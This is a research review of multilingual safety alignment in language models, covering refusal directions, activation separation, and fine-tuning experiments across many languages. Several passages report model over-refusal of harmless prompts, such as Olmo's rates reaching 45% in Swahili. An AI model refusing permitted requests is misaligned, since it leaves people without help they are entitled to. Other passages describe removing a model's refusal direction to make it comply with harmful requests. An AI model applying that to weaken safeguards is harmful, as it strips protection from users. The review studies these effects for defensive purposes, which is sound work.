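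In all five models, alignment separated toxic from non-toxic text more in English than in any other language. But in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, toxic and non-toxic Hindi sentences were further apart than English ones before alignment, and alignment brought them closer together. Meta lists Hindi among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, so its alignment data probably included some Hindi. If so, adding data in a language doesn't reliably increase the separation in that language, which fits poorly with Verma and Bharadwaj's conclusion.

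The Chinese results suggest a problem with the measure. Although Qwen comes from a Chinese company, toxic and non-toxic Chinese sentences overlapped almost completely in the model both before and after alignment. Each language had its own dataset, so the Chinese toxic sentences may have been harder to tell from the harmless ones. The sentences were also examples of toxic language rather than requests for help. A polite question about making a bomb contains no toxic language, and a model can reasonably translate or discuss an insult without refusing.

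Verma and Bharadwaj call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that it covers only three languages besides English, none of them low-resource. They attribute the gap partly to reward models being less accurate in languages with little preference data, but they didn't measure that accuracy. The main limitation is that they didn't fine-tune any model. They showed that alignment changes activations unevenly across languages and inferred that training in each language would correct this. The same results would also support finding better ways to transfer alignment from English, which they recommend exploring where collecting human preferences isn't feasible.

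### A refusal direction shared across languages

Other researchers use actual requests and look for the part of the activations that influences refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the idea for English. To find this refusal direction, researchers subtract one average from another:

r = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

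A prompt's position along r gives it a score, like the single numbers in the example above. Moving a harmless prompt's activations far enough along r makes the model refuse it, so r influences refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The directions were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to the activations increased refusals in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, it cut the unsafe-answer rate from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, and to zero in most of the other languages. These results suggest that the model doesn't need to learn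 refusal from scratch in each language.

But harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 0 when the groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba scored between 0.22 and 0.32. Harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse lay between the two groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that models have the same refusal direction across languages but separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly along it in languages other than English.

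The silhouette score predicts behaviour poorly, though. Yoruba scored higher than German in Llama (0.32 against 0.22), but Llama gave unsafe answers to 82.9% of the Yoruba prompts and 3.5% of the German ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts were tightly clustered, which raises the score even if the cluster is close to the harmless prompts.

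Verma and Bharadwaj's distances match the unsafe-answer rates Wang and colleagues measured somewhat better. In the three models both studies cover, the Bhattacharyya distance falls from English to German to Chinese, and the rates rise in the same order. But the distances don't predict how large the rates are. Qwen and Gemma-2 have almost the same distance in Chinese, yet Qwen's unsafe-answer rate was 14.9% and Gemma-2's was 3.1%.

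Yoruba was the only language in the study in which the models mostly failed to refuse. A follow-up, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), examined more low-resource languages. Directions computed from well-aligned or partly aligned languages affected refusal in many others, but directions computed from badly aligned languages had no reliable effect in any language, including other badly aligned ones. This may be because, in a language where a model almost never refuses, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts reflects their topics and contains little that leads to a refusal. The follow-up also found that the similarity between two languages' directions is not a simple predictor of whether one language's direction works in the other.

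### Evidence that the English signal is missing

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that refusal barely transfers to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected the translations, then adapted each prompt to local usage and culture while keeping its harmful intent.

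For each language L, Oppong and colleagues computed r_L, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for safe prompts in that language. They then calculated how much of the English direction r_en it retained:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The retained share is the cosine similarity of the two arrows multiplied by the length of r_L relative to r_en. A low share can therefore come from a shorter arrow or a different direction. An arrow that points the same way as the English one but is a tenth as long retains 10%, and so does an arrow of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.1. A negative share means that harmful prompts score lower on the English direction than safe prompts in the same language. The table gives the retained share for the literal translations, in per cent, at layer 16.

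| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Native speakers who reviewed the models' answers also found Llama comparatively better at refusing in Swahili, which is some behavioural evidence for the geometric result.

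Oppong and colleagues interpret the low figures as a routing failure, in which the models represent the harmful content but don't connect it to refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal and localised prompts had very similar activations within each language, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. This is weak evidence that the models understood the prompts, because even a model with little grasp of Twi could produce similar activations for both versions. The two versions share a topic and probably many words, and the researchers measured both relative to the same average of safe prompts.

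The speakers' review suggests more than one cause. One Mistral answer complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which looks like a clear routing failure. But Qwen often answered Twi prompts in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and its Amharic output contained corrupted script. AfriqueQwen, a fourth model in the study, copied Twi prompts back or inserted Bible verses. These failures look more like poor comprehension or poor command of the written language. Oppong and colleagues warn that models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations before the refusal mechanism acts on them.

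Their evidence is also correlational, and it doesn't include the retained share for a language in which the same models refuse reliably. Without that comparison, it's hard to judge how low 10% is. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable moderately resourced language exists for models of this size. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to only 6.1% of the Arabic prompts and 3.5% of the German ones, so either language could have provided a useful baseline.

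*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), links the geometry to behaviour more directly. It reports that the models' representations of harmful and harmless prompts are much closer together in low-resource languages than in English, and that this reduction in separation correlates strongly with the rate of unsafe answers. It also uses the reduction as a training signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation is consistent with both poor comprehension and a routing failure, since either could reduce the separation.

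### Can a shared direction and a missing signal both be true?

A model could use the same refusal direction in every language but activate it too weakly in some. Imagine a model that refuses any prompt scoring above 6 along this direction. In English, harmless prompts score from 0 to 2 and harmful ones from 8 to 10, so the model refuses exactly the harmful ones. In Amharic, harmless prompts score from −1 to 1 and harmful ones from 3 to 5. A threshold of 2 along the same direction would still separate the two groups, but the model answers every harmful Amharic prompt because none scores above 6.

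Aziz and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma still refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen.

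They then computed one refusal direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored prompts in all 23 languages on it. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 is perfect. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were well above 0.5. Some languages had a high AUC but few refusals. Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and adding more of the direction to their activations restored many of the missing refusals. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones.

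These results reconcile most of the other findings. A direction can be parallel across languages, as Wang and colleagues found, even when harmful prompts lie too close to harmless ones along it, as the ICML paper reports. Aziz and colleagues therefore consider weak understanding alone an incomplete explanation for the gap. They say that both Wang's group and Verma and Bharadwaj rely on that explanation alone.

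Oppong and colleagues found that most of the cosine similarities between r_L and r_en were close to zero. This is harder to explain with a shared but weakly activated direction, because r_L would then be shorter than r_en but point the same way. For Twi in Qwen, r_L was about 60% as long as r_en but had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, so most of the loss came from the difference in direction. The two studies also appear to disagree about Swahili in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts tended to score higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues found that they scored slightly lower on average.

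Differences in method might explain this. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most influenced refusal, which was layer 10 in Llama, whereas Oppong and colleagues' main results come from layer 16 in every model. A signal could be present at layer 10 and disappear before layer 16. But this can't easily explain the disagreement over Qwen, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 15, just one layer earlier. The prompts may matter more. Aziz and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues in combining blatantly harmful requests with everyday instructions from a general dataset. A model that recognises a few words for weapons or theft could separate such prompts without understanding them. The harmful content in Do-Not-Answer's questions may be harder to detect. Running both sets of prompts through both analyses, with German as a control, would help settle the matter.

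The evidence so far better supports a shared direction that low-resource languages activate too weakly than a complete absence of transfer. Aziz and colleagues covered more languages, compared them with languages in which the models refuse reliably, and tested whether changing the score changes the behaviour. However, their title overstates their results. They showed that a total absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, but partial understanding might. The models that scored close to chance on exams in Amharic and Yoruba could often separate harmful from harmless prompts in those languages. Fixing only the refusal would make such a model safer, but it would still be of little use to an Amharic speaker.

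The mix of causes also varies by language and model. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and only 1.0% of harmless ones. After Aziz and colleagues corrected the scores, nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful prompts that their classifier had mistaken for harmless. About two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were prompts that the model answered even though the classifier had correctly marked them as harmful.

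Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer models can behave very differently. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of the harmful Amharic prompts in Aziz and colleagues' test. In the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the newer Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the Amharic prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B to 2.3%. The tests aren't directly comparable, because one counts refusals and the other unsafe answers. Still, having little Amharic text doesn't have to lead to weak refusal in Amharic. The newer Qwen is larger and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

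### Safety features tied to particular languages

A single direction is a coarse summary of the activations, and averages that look parallel can hide differences in their components. *When Safety Speaks a Language* examines those components with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers searched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in eight languages, for features that predict whether an answer will be harmful and others that predict the prompt's language.

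The safety features became informative mainly in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the features associated with harmful answers were most similar to the language features in those layers, so the models' processing of harm partly overlapped with their processing of language identity. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature were largely separate in the late layers. Gemma also refused most often in low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests. This fits the idea that keeping safety features separate from language features helps refusals transfer, but three models are too few to establish it.

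The researchers tested this overlap by suppressing the five features most associated with harmful answers to Hindi prompts. All three models then gave harmful answers less often, but Llama and Qwen also became less fluent and produced much less of their output in Hindi. Gemma mostly stayed in Hindi, and 95.4% of its answers were still highly fluent.

In the late layers, English shared fewer safety features with the other languages than they shared with each other. In Qwen, for instance, features for harmful answers in Arabic and Russian had a similarity of 0.68, while the similarity between English and any other language was at most 0.25. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' parallel directions, but they averaged over all the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, whereas this comparison uses only the top five features in each language and selects them by the model's answers.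 If the result holds with more features, English may be a worse source for transferring safety than its share of the training data suggests. The researchers can't say whether pre-training, alignment or model design causes the differences between the models.

### Harms that English data never covered

Harmful content can also be specific to a place. A model might refuse an insult about a group that appears often in English text but miss a Hausa proverb that people use to demean a neighbouring community. Even perfect Hausa and a strong refusal signal wouldn't help if the model hadn't learned how people use the proverb.

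Oppong and colleagues' localised prompts offer a limited test. Localisation weakened the link to refusal in some cases, such as Hausa in Qwen, where the retained share fell from 1.0% for the literal translations to −2.2% for the localised prompts. But it rose slightly for Swahili in Llama and Amharic in Qwen, and no retained share changed by more than about three percentage points. Localisation also had little room to reduce refusals, because the average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was only 1.05% for the literal translations (and 1.15% for the localised prompts).

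The speakers also adapted the localised prompts from English ones. These prompts can show whether local wording hides a harm that English data already covers, but they are less suited to finding harms with no English counterpart. To find those, people who know the place have to write the prompts themselves.

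## Does fine-tuning in other languages work better than fine-tuning in English alone?

Fine-tuning on several languages often improves a model's performance in languages other than English more than fine-tuning on English alone, but English data works surprisingly well and is sometimes better. The evidence that every language needs its own data is weaker, since models also improve in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. In an experiment with equal amounts of refusal data, English examples worked slightly better on average than examples in the test language.

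### What a fair test needs

A fair test would fine-tune copies of one model on equal amounts of data, varying only the languages. One copy would get only English data and serve as the control, while another would get data in several languages. Without the control, researchers can't tell whether an improvement in Swahili came from the Swahili examples or from the English ones in the mix. If the multilingual copy gets more data, it may do better for that reason alone.

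"The same amount" is ambiguous, though. A developer who wants 12,000 examples could collect 12,000 different English prompts or translate 1,000 prompts into 12 languages. The translated dataset would cover a twelfth as many different requests.

To learn whether a language needs its own data, researchers also need to train a copy of the model on all the data except that language's, then score every copy for unsafe answers, over-refusal and general ability. None of the main studies does all of this. They also start from different models, so researchers can't combine their results into a single estimate.

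### English-only training against toxic text

The strongest result for English-only training concerns toxic language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to fine-tune six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the models toxic opening lines in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. An opening line counted as a failure if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated at least one of its 25 continuations as toxic.

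The failure rate of mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The other five models' failure rates started between 45.6% and 64.2% and ended between 6.3% and 23.2%. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less than the two small ones. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained the larger models through adapters, which changed less than 2% of the parameters, but fully retrained the small ones.

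To explain the transfer, they examined mGPT's 196,608 neurons, units that each make certain words more likely when they fire. Using English text, they identified 36 neurons that contributed to toxic output. Some of these promote related words in several languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Suppressing all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English-only DPO had also made these neurons fire less in every language. English training therefore seems to have reduced toxicity in other languages by acting on shared neurons.

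Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It fell more in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by testing how well the model's activations match a sentence with its English translation, and the correlation between this score and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73.

The study shows that English data can greatly reduce toxicity in other languages, but without a multilingual run, it can't show whether multilingual data would reduce it more. It provides little evidence about low-resource languages, which Perspective API doesn't support. The training also made the text less fluent. mGPT's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is, rose from 18.7 to 23.7.

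Developers can also reduce toxicity by tuning for a single language variety. One project, reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues, fine-tuned a model for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. It used SFT followed by a method that learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, and toxicity fell by 99%. This shows that such tuning can work, but standard English data might have worked too.

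### Multilingual training for more helpful answers

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, came closer to a fair test, though for helpfulness rather than safety. They started from Aya 23 8B, a model that had already gone through SFT in 23 languages but had no preference tuning. They kept the budget at 50,000 prompts and compared three mixes:

- English only
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
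- All 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each

A fourth run used 230,000 prompts in the 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya. Since GPT-4 Turbo could rate two answers as tied, a win rate slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the tuned model was worse.

With DPO and the fixed budget, the average win rate rose from 43.3% for English-only data to 47.0% for data in all 23 languages. With reinforcement learning, it rose from 46.4% to as much as 53.4%. In the 18 languages missing from the five-language mix, English-only training won 46.3% of comparisons, while the five-language mix won up to 54.9%. Replacing four fifths of the English prompts with prompts in four other languages therefore raised the win rate in languages that neither dataset contained.

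The best model in the study had an average win rate of 54.4%, slightly higher than the best model fine-tuned on all 23 languages. It was therefore probably fine-tuned on the five-language mix. If so, fine-tuning on five varied languages worked at least as well on average as fine-tuning on all 23.

Part of the advantage may come from how Dang and colleagues built the preference pairs. For a Turkish prompt, for example, one model answered in English and the researchers machine-translated its answer into Turkish, while another model answered directly in Turkish. The reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one in 91% of pairs. Training on these pairs therefore taught the fine-tuned model to avoid the stilted style of translated text, which English pairs can't teach.

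The study is limited evidence about alignment in general. It measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, with prompts that avoid local references, and didn't report unsafe answers or over-refusal. Aya's earlier training in all 23 languages may have made transfer easier than it would be in a model aligned mostly in English.

### Early failures in low-resource languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion about safety in *The Language Barrier*. They translated an English preference dataset into nine other languages, which gave them data in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They tried both SFT and reinforcement learning on the unaligned version of Llama-2-7B, using the combined data, and compared the results with Meta's chat version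 of Llama 2.

Their harmful rate is the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful, so it excludes replies that were nonsense or did not address the prompt. The table gives this rate and the percentage of all answers that were relevant.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned Llama 2 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
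| Multilingual SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Multilingual reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Multilingual supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages but by only 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on one language at a time did no better. Data in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language helped neither group. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was pre-training, because a model that has seen little Igbo can't learn much from Igbo alignment data.

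The results are even weaker when harmful answers are measured as a share of all harmful prompts. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives a rough estimate of this figure, which was about 20% in the low-resource languages both before and after SFT. The model refused more often after SFT, but the extra refusals seem to have replaced nonsense rather than harmful answers.

Poor translation could also explain some of the failure. Shen and colleagues used a fairly small translation model for the training data, the test prompts and the replies. If its Kamba was garbled, the Kamba training examples were too. The experiment shows that machine-translated data did little for an English-heavy model from 2023, but not that better data would also fail. Newer models have since improved in some of the same languages.

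### A closer test with 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, comes closest to testing this directly for refusals. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant reply as the rejected one. Models generated the prompts separately in each language rather than translating them from one English set.

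The researchers started with versions of Llama-3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed. They then applied DPO with four language mixes and tested every model on 1,400 harmful prompts in each language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, lower-resource |
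|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning on English data alone removed most of the unsafe answers in both models. In the larger model, however, many remained in some languages. The unsafe-answer rate was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. In the results for the smaller 8B model, English-only training did better than the 12-language mix, although the paper's text claims that the mix gave the lowest rates for both models.

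The amount of data could explain much of the 70B result. The English-only dataset is a twelfth the size of the full one, and the unsafe-answer rate falls steadily as the datasets grow. The larger datasets also cover more languages, so comparing the four mixes can't separate the effect of size from the effect of language coverage.

The English-only 8B model also replied less often in the language of the prompt, a problem that its unsafe-answer rate does not measure. For German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40%, so a Slovak speaker might get a safe answer in the wrong language. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language after every kind of training.

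To compare languages with equal amounts of data, Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. Averaged over these languages, the unsafe-answer rate on prompts in a given language was 3.4% after training in that language and 2.7% after training in English. Own-language training did better in German, French, Czech and Slovenian, while English training did better in the other seven. In French, own-language training gave a rate of 1.1%, against 4.3% for English training, but in Portuguese it gave 4.9% against 0.4%.

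These differences are small, and equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal quality. A review of 100 examples per language found that the rejected answer was actually dangerous in 93% of the English examples but only 63% of the French and 57% of the German ones. Even so, own-language data had no consistent advantage in reducing unsafe answers.

Safety training transferred much less well from Latvian to English than from English to Latvian. After training on Latvian alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the Latvian prompts but 35.0% of the English ones. After training on English alone, it gave unsafe answers to only 6.2% of the Latvian prompts. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a similar asymmetry in refusal directions. Removing the English direction made a model comply with harmful requests in every language tested, but removing the Bashkir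 direction led to only 6% compliance in English, and removing the Tajik direction led to 33%. In both studies, refusal transferred better from the languages that models know best.

RefusEU may make transfer from English look easier than it usually is, because it starts from safety-trained Llama models with the refusal direction removed. Removing that direction may leave much of what the models learned about harm intact. If the languages share the direction, English examples could restore refusal in all of them at once. A model that never learned to refuse in Slovenian might need more than English examples.

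The four mixes barely affected general knowledge, lowering the average score on Global-MMLU, the translated multiple-choice exam, by at most about 0.3 percentage points. The researchers did not make over-refusal a main measure, although the risk was considerable because every training example rewarded a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail and found an average unsafe-answer rate of 0.0% in nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is in RefusEU. That could reflect excellent transfer, or the model may have learned to refuse almost anything that resembles a test prompt.

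Other experiments also give mixed results. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that restricting the training data to high-resource languages raised Gemma-2-9B's unsafe-answer rate from 7.8% to 42.9% on one benchmark and from 10.9% to 23.5% on another. Its method trains only selected neurons, so the effect may differ with ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and Brandao, however, got disappointing results from combining English and Italian data.

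### Results from training on 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues ran a broader experiment and measured over-refusal as well as safety. Their training data covers 44 languages and includes some prompts with local names and groups. It contains about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. They trained the Apertus models on the full mix, and Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples.

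After SFT, the researchers applied DPO to each model's own answers. The table shows results before training, after SFT and after DPO, in that order. The first two columns of figures are averages over HarmBench prompts in up to 60 languages. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems in English. All figures are percentages, and higher is better only for GSM8K.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
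|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

After training, all four models gave fewer unsafe answers. The two Apertus models also refused fewer harmless prompts, so safety training doesn't have to increase over-refusal. The DPO data probably helped, since 91% of the pairs for Apertus-8B taught the model to answer a harmless prompt rather than refuse it. Apertus-v1.5 was already fairly safe, and it improved mainly in over-refusal, which fell from 23.2% to 6.0%.

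Olmo became safer, but with a much larger rise in over-refusal, which affected almost only people who don't use English. Its over-refusal rate in English hardly changed (10.3% before and 10.1% after), but it rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 1.1% to 36.2% in Korean.

The exact rates depend on the judge, as in the earlier measurements. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models rejudge 5,000 answers from Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The second judges agreed only moderately with the first about which answers were unsafe, but they also found large reductions in unsafe answers. Most of the over-refusal that appeared after SFT consisted of partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals.

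The general instruction data probably contributed more to the losses in mathematics than the multilingual safety data did. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this, and one of their additional runs supports it. When they trained an unaligned Llama on the safety data alone, its GSM8K score went from 56.0% to 56.3%. However, an unaligned Apertus lost about five points in the same test, so the safety data may also do some harm.

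The experiment has no English-only control. According to the appendix, all the fine-tuned models use the same data, apart from some runs that omit the general instructions. The results show that a multilingual mix can make a model safer in many languages, but not how much of the improvement depends on the examples in other languages. An English-only mix with the same number of examples might have produced most of the improvement.

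Still, these results suggest that Shen and colleagues' pessimism was too general. Their five low-resource languages included Hausa and Urdu. Neither was in the new training data, yet Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-answer rate fell from 8.7% to 3.6% in Hausa and from 22.8% to 1.5% in Urdu. The newer model had already gone through alignment and probably knew both languages better than Llama 2 did, which fits the earlier view that pre-training limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

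### Why toxicity, refusal and helpfulness transfer differently

Reducing toxicity may require the least training data in the target language, because the model only has to stop producing certain kinds of text, not judge whether a request is acceptable. Li and colleagues found that a few shared neurons promote such text in many languages, so suppressing those neurons in English also suppresses them in other languages.

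In RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues later checked this result on two multilingual toxicity benchmarks, including the one Li and colleagues had used, as well as running their own test. On the toxicity benchmarks, unsafe-answer rates fell from roughly 20% to below 5% after every kind of training, including English-only, with only minor differences between the language mixes. Yet the mix clearly affected how the 70B model answered harmful requests. The same fine-tuned model can therefore show nearly complete transfer on one kind of test and incomplete transfer on another.

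Evidence on refusal directions suggests that refusal depends on a signal shared across languages, which prompts in low-resource languages may activate too weakly. Fine-tuning on English examples can strengthen the link between this signal and refusal, but this helps less in languages where the signal is weak. The model must also learn to answer harmless requests, which may be harder to learn from English examples if it misses the details that make a request in another language harmless.

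Helpfulness depends more on the language itself. A good Turkish answer has to be relevant and accurate, as in English, but it also has to read like natural Turkish. English preference pairs can teach the model to be relevant, concise or well organised, but not which of two Turkish phrasings is better. Reinforcement learning on Turkish prompts gives the model feedback on its own Turkish writing, which may explain why reinforcement learning benefited so much from extra languages in the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

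Even within helpfulness, transfer varies by task. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference tuning on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages. They also cite a summarisation study in which English reward models worked well across languages. A model can rely less on what it knows in a language when summarising than when answering questions without a source text, because a summary has to stay close to a text that the user supplies.

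The measures may exaggerate these differences. Garbled text usually counts as non-toxic, so a loss of fluency can improve a model's toxicity score, but the same text would lose a helpfulness comparison. Researchers would need to test the same models on all three tasks, checking equally carefully for incoherent answers in each, to find out how much of the difference is real.

### What unseen languages can show

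Neuwinger and colleagues tested their models in 16 languages that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after SFT and DPO, excluding English.

| Model | 43 languages in the training data | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

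Seen and unseen languages ended up with almost the same unsafe-answer rate. Olmo's rate fell by fewer percentage points in unseen languages, but it also started lower there. Close relatives in the training data may explain the improvement in some unseen languages, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. They can't explain it in Basque, which has no known relatives, yet Llama's unsafe-answer rate there fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

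Such gains are an argument for multilingual data only if they exceed what English-only data would achieve. Dang and colleagues made that comparison for helpfulness and found that a mix of languages worked better. This is probably because English-only examples let the model tie a behaviour to features of English, whereas a mix rewards it for responding to the meaning the examples share. For safety, the RefusEU results are less clear, and the larger experiment has no control.

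The same gains weaken the case for collecting data in every language. Llama's unsafe-answer rate in Basque fell to 1.5% without any Basque data, so adding Basque examples can lower it by at most another 1.5 points on this test. A developer might do more good by improving the shared data or covering a language where the model still fails. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) takes this idea further by training the internal pathways that languages share, and reports better results than with ordinary SFT or DPO.

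Language-specific data could help more with over-refusal. Llama became safer in Basque, but its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 10.7%. The rate also rose from 0.0% to 14.8% in Irish and from 8.3% to 16.4% in Icelandic, which were also missing from the training data. After training, the average across all non-English languages was only 5.3%. In Basque, Irish and Icelandic, the tendency to refuse seems to have transferred better than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless examples in Irish might therefore help more than adding harmful ones.

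Transfer was also weak for some languages. Apertus-8B's unsafe-answer rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though its training data included Amharic. Olmo may have learned to follow Amharic prompts better without learning to refuse the harmful ones.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an even larger exception. In one model, the unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail was still 96.2% in one language after ordinary SFT and 94.9% after DPO, while the rates in most other languages were below 16%. Someone who saw only the averages, 17.1% and 19.5%, could easily miss that almost every harmful prompt in that language still succeeded.

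## Is translated data enough, or must it be written for each language and culture?

Translated data can teach a model or a safety filter about harms that are much the same everywhere, such as burglary, but it leaves out harms that exist only in certain places. Evidence that locally adapted data works better overall is limited. In the clearest comparison, translating English examples into eight languages raised a safety filter's average score by about 17 points, and adapting some of them to local culture raised it by one more point.

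### What translation loses

Unlike a translated prompt, a localised one refers to people, groups, events or norms from the place where people speak the language. The difference can matter even for an innocent question. Suppose someone asks in Malay how much chewing gum to take to their cousins as a present. The model can simply answer if the cousins live in Malaysia, but Singapore bans the import of ordinary chewing gum, so the same answer could get the traveller fined there. A better translation wouldn't help, because the words are the same in both cases. The model needs to know the law and ask where the cousins live.

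Tests translated from English are unlikely to check this kind of knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues list two benchmarks that are built from rules instead: UbuntuGuard, which they describe as the first policy-based safety benchmark for African languages, and ML-Bench, which draws on regional regulations and covers 14 languages. They also cite a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

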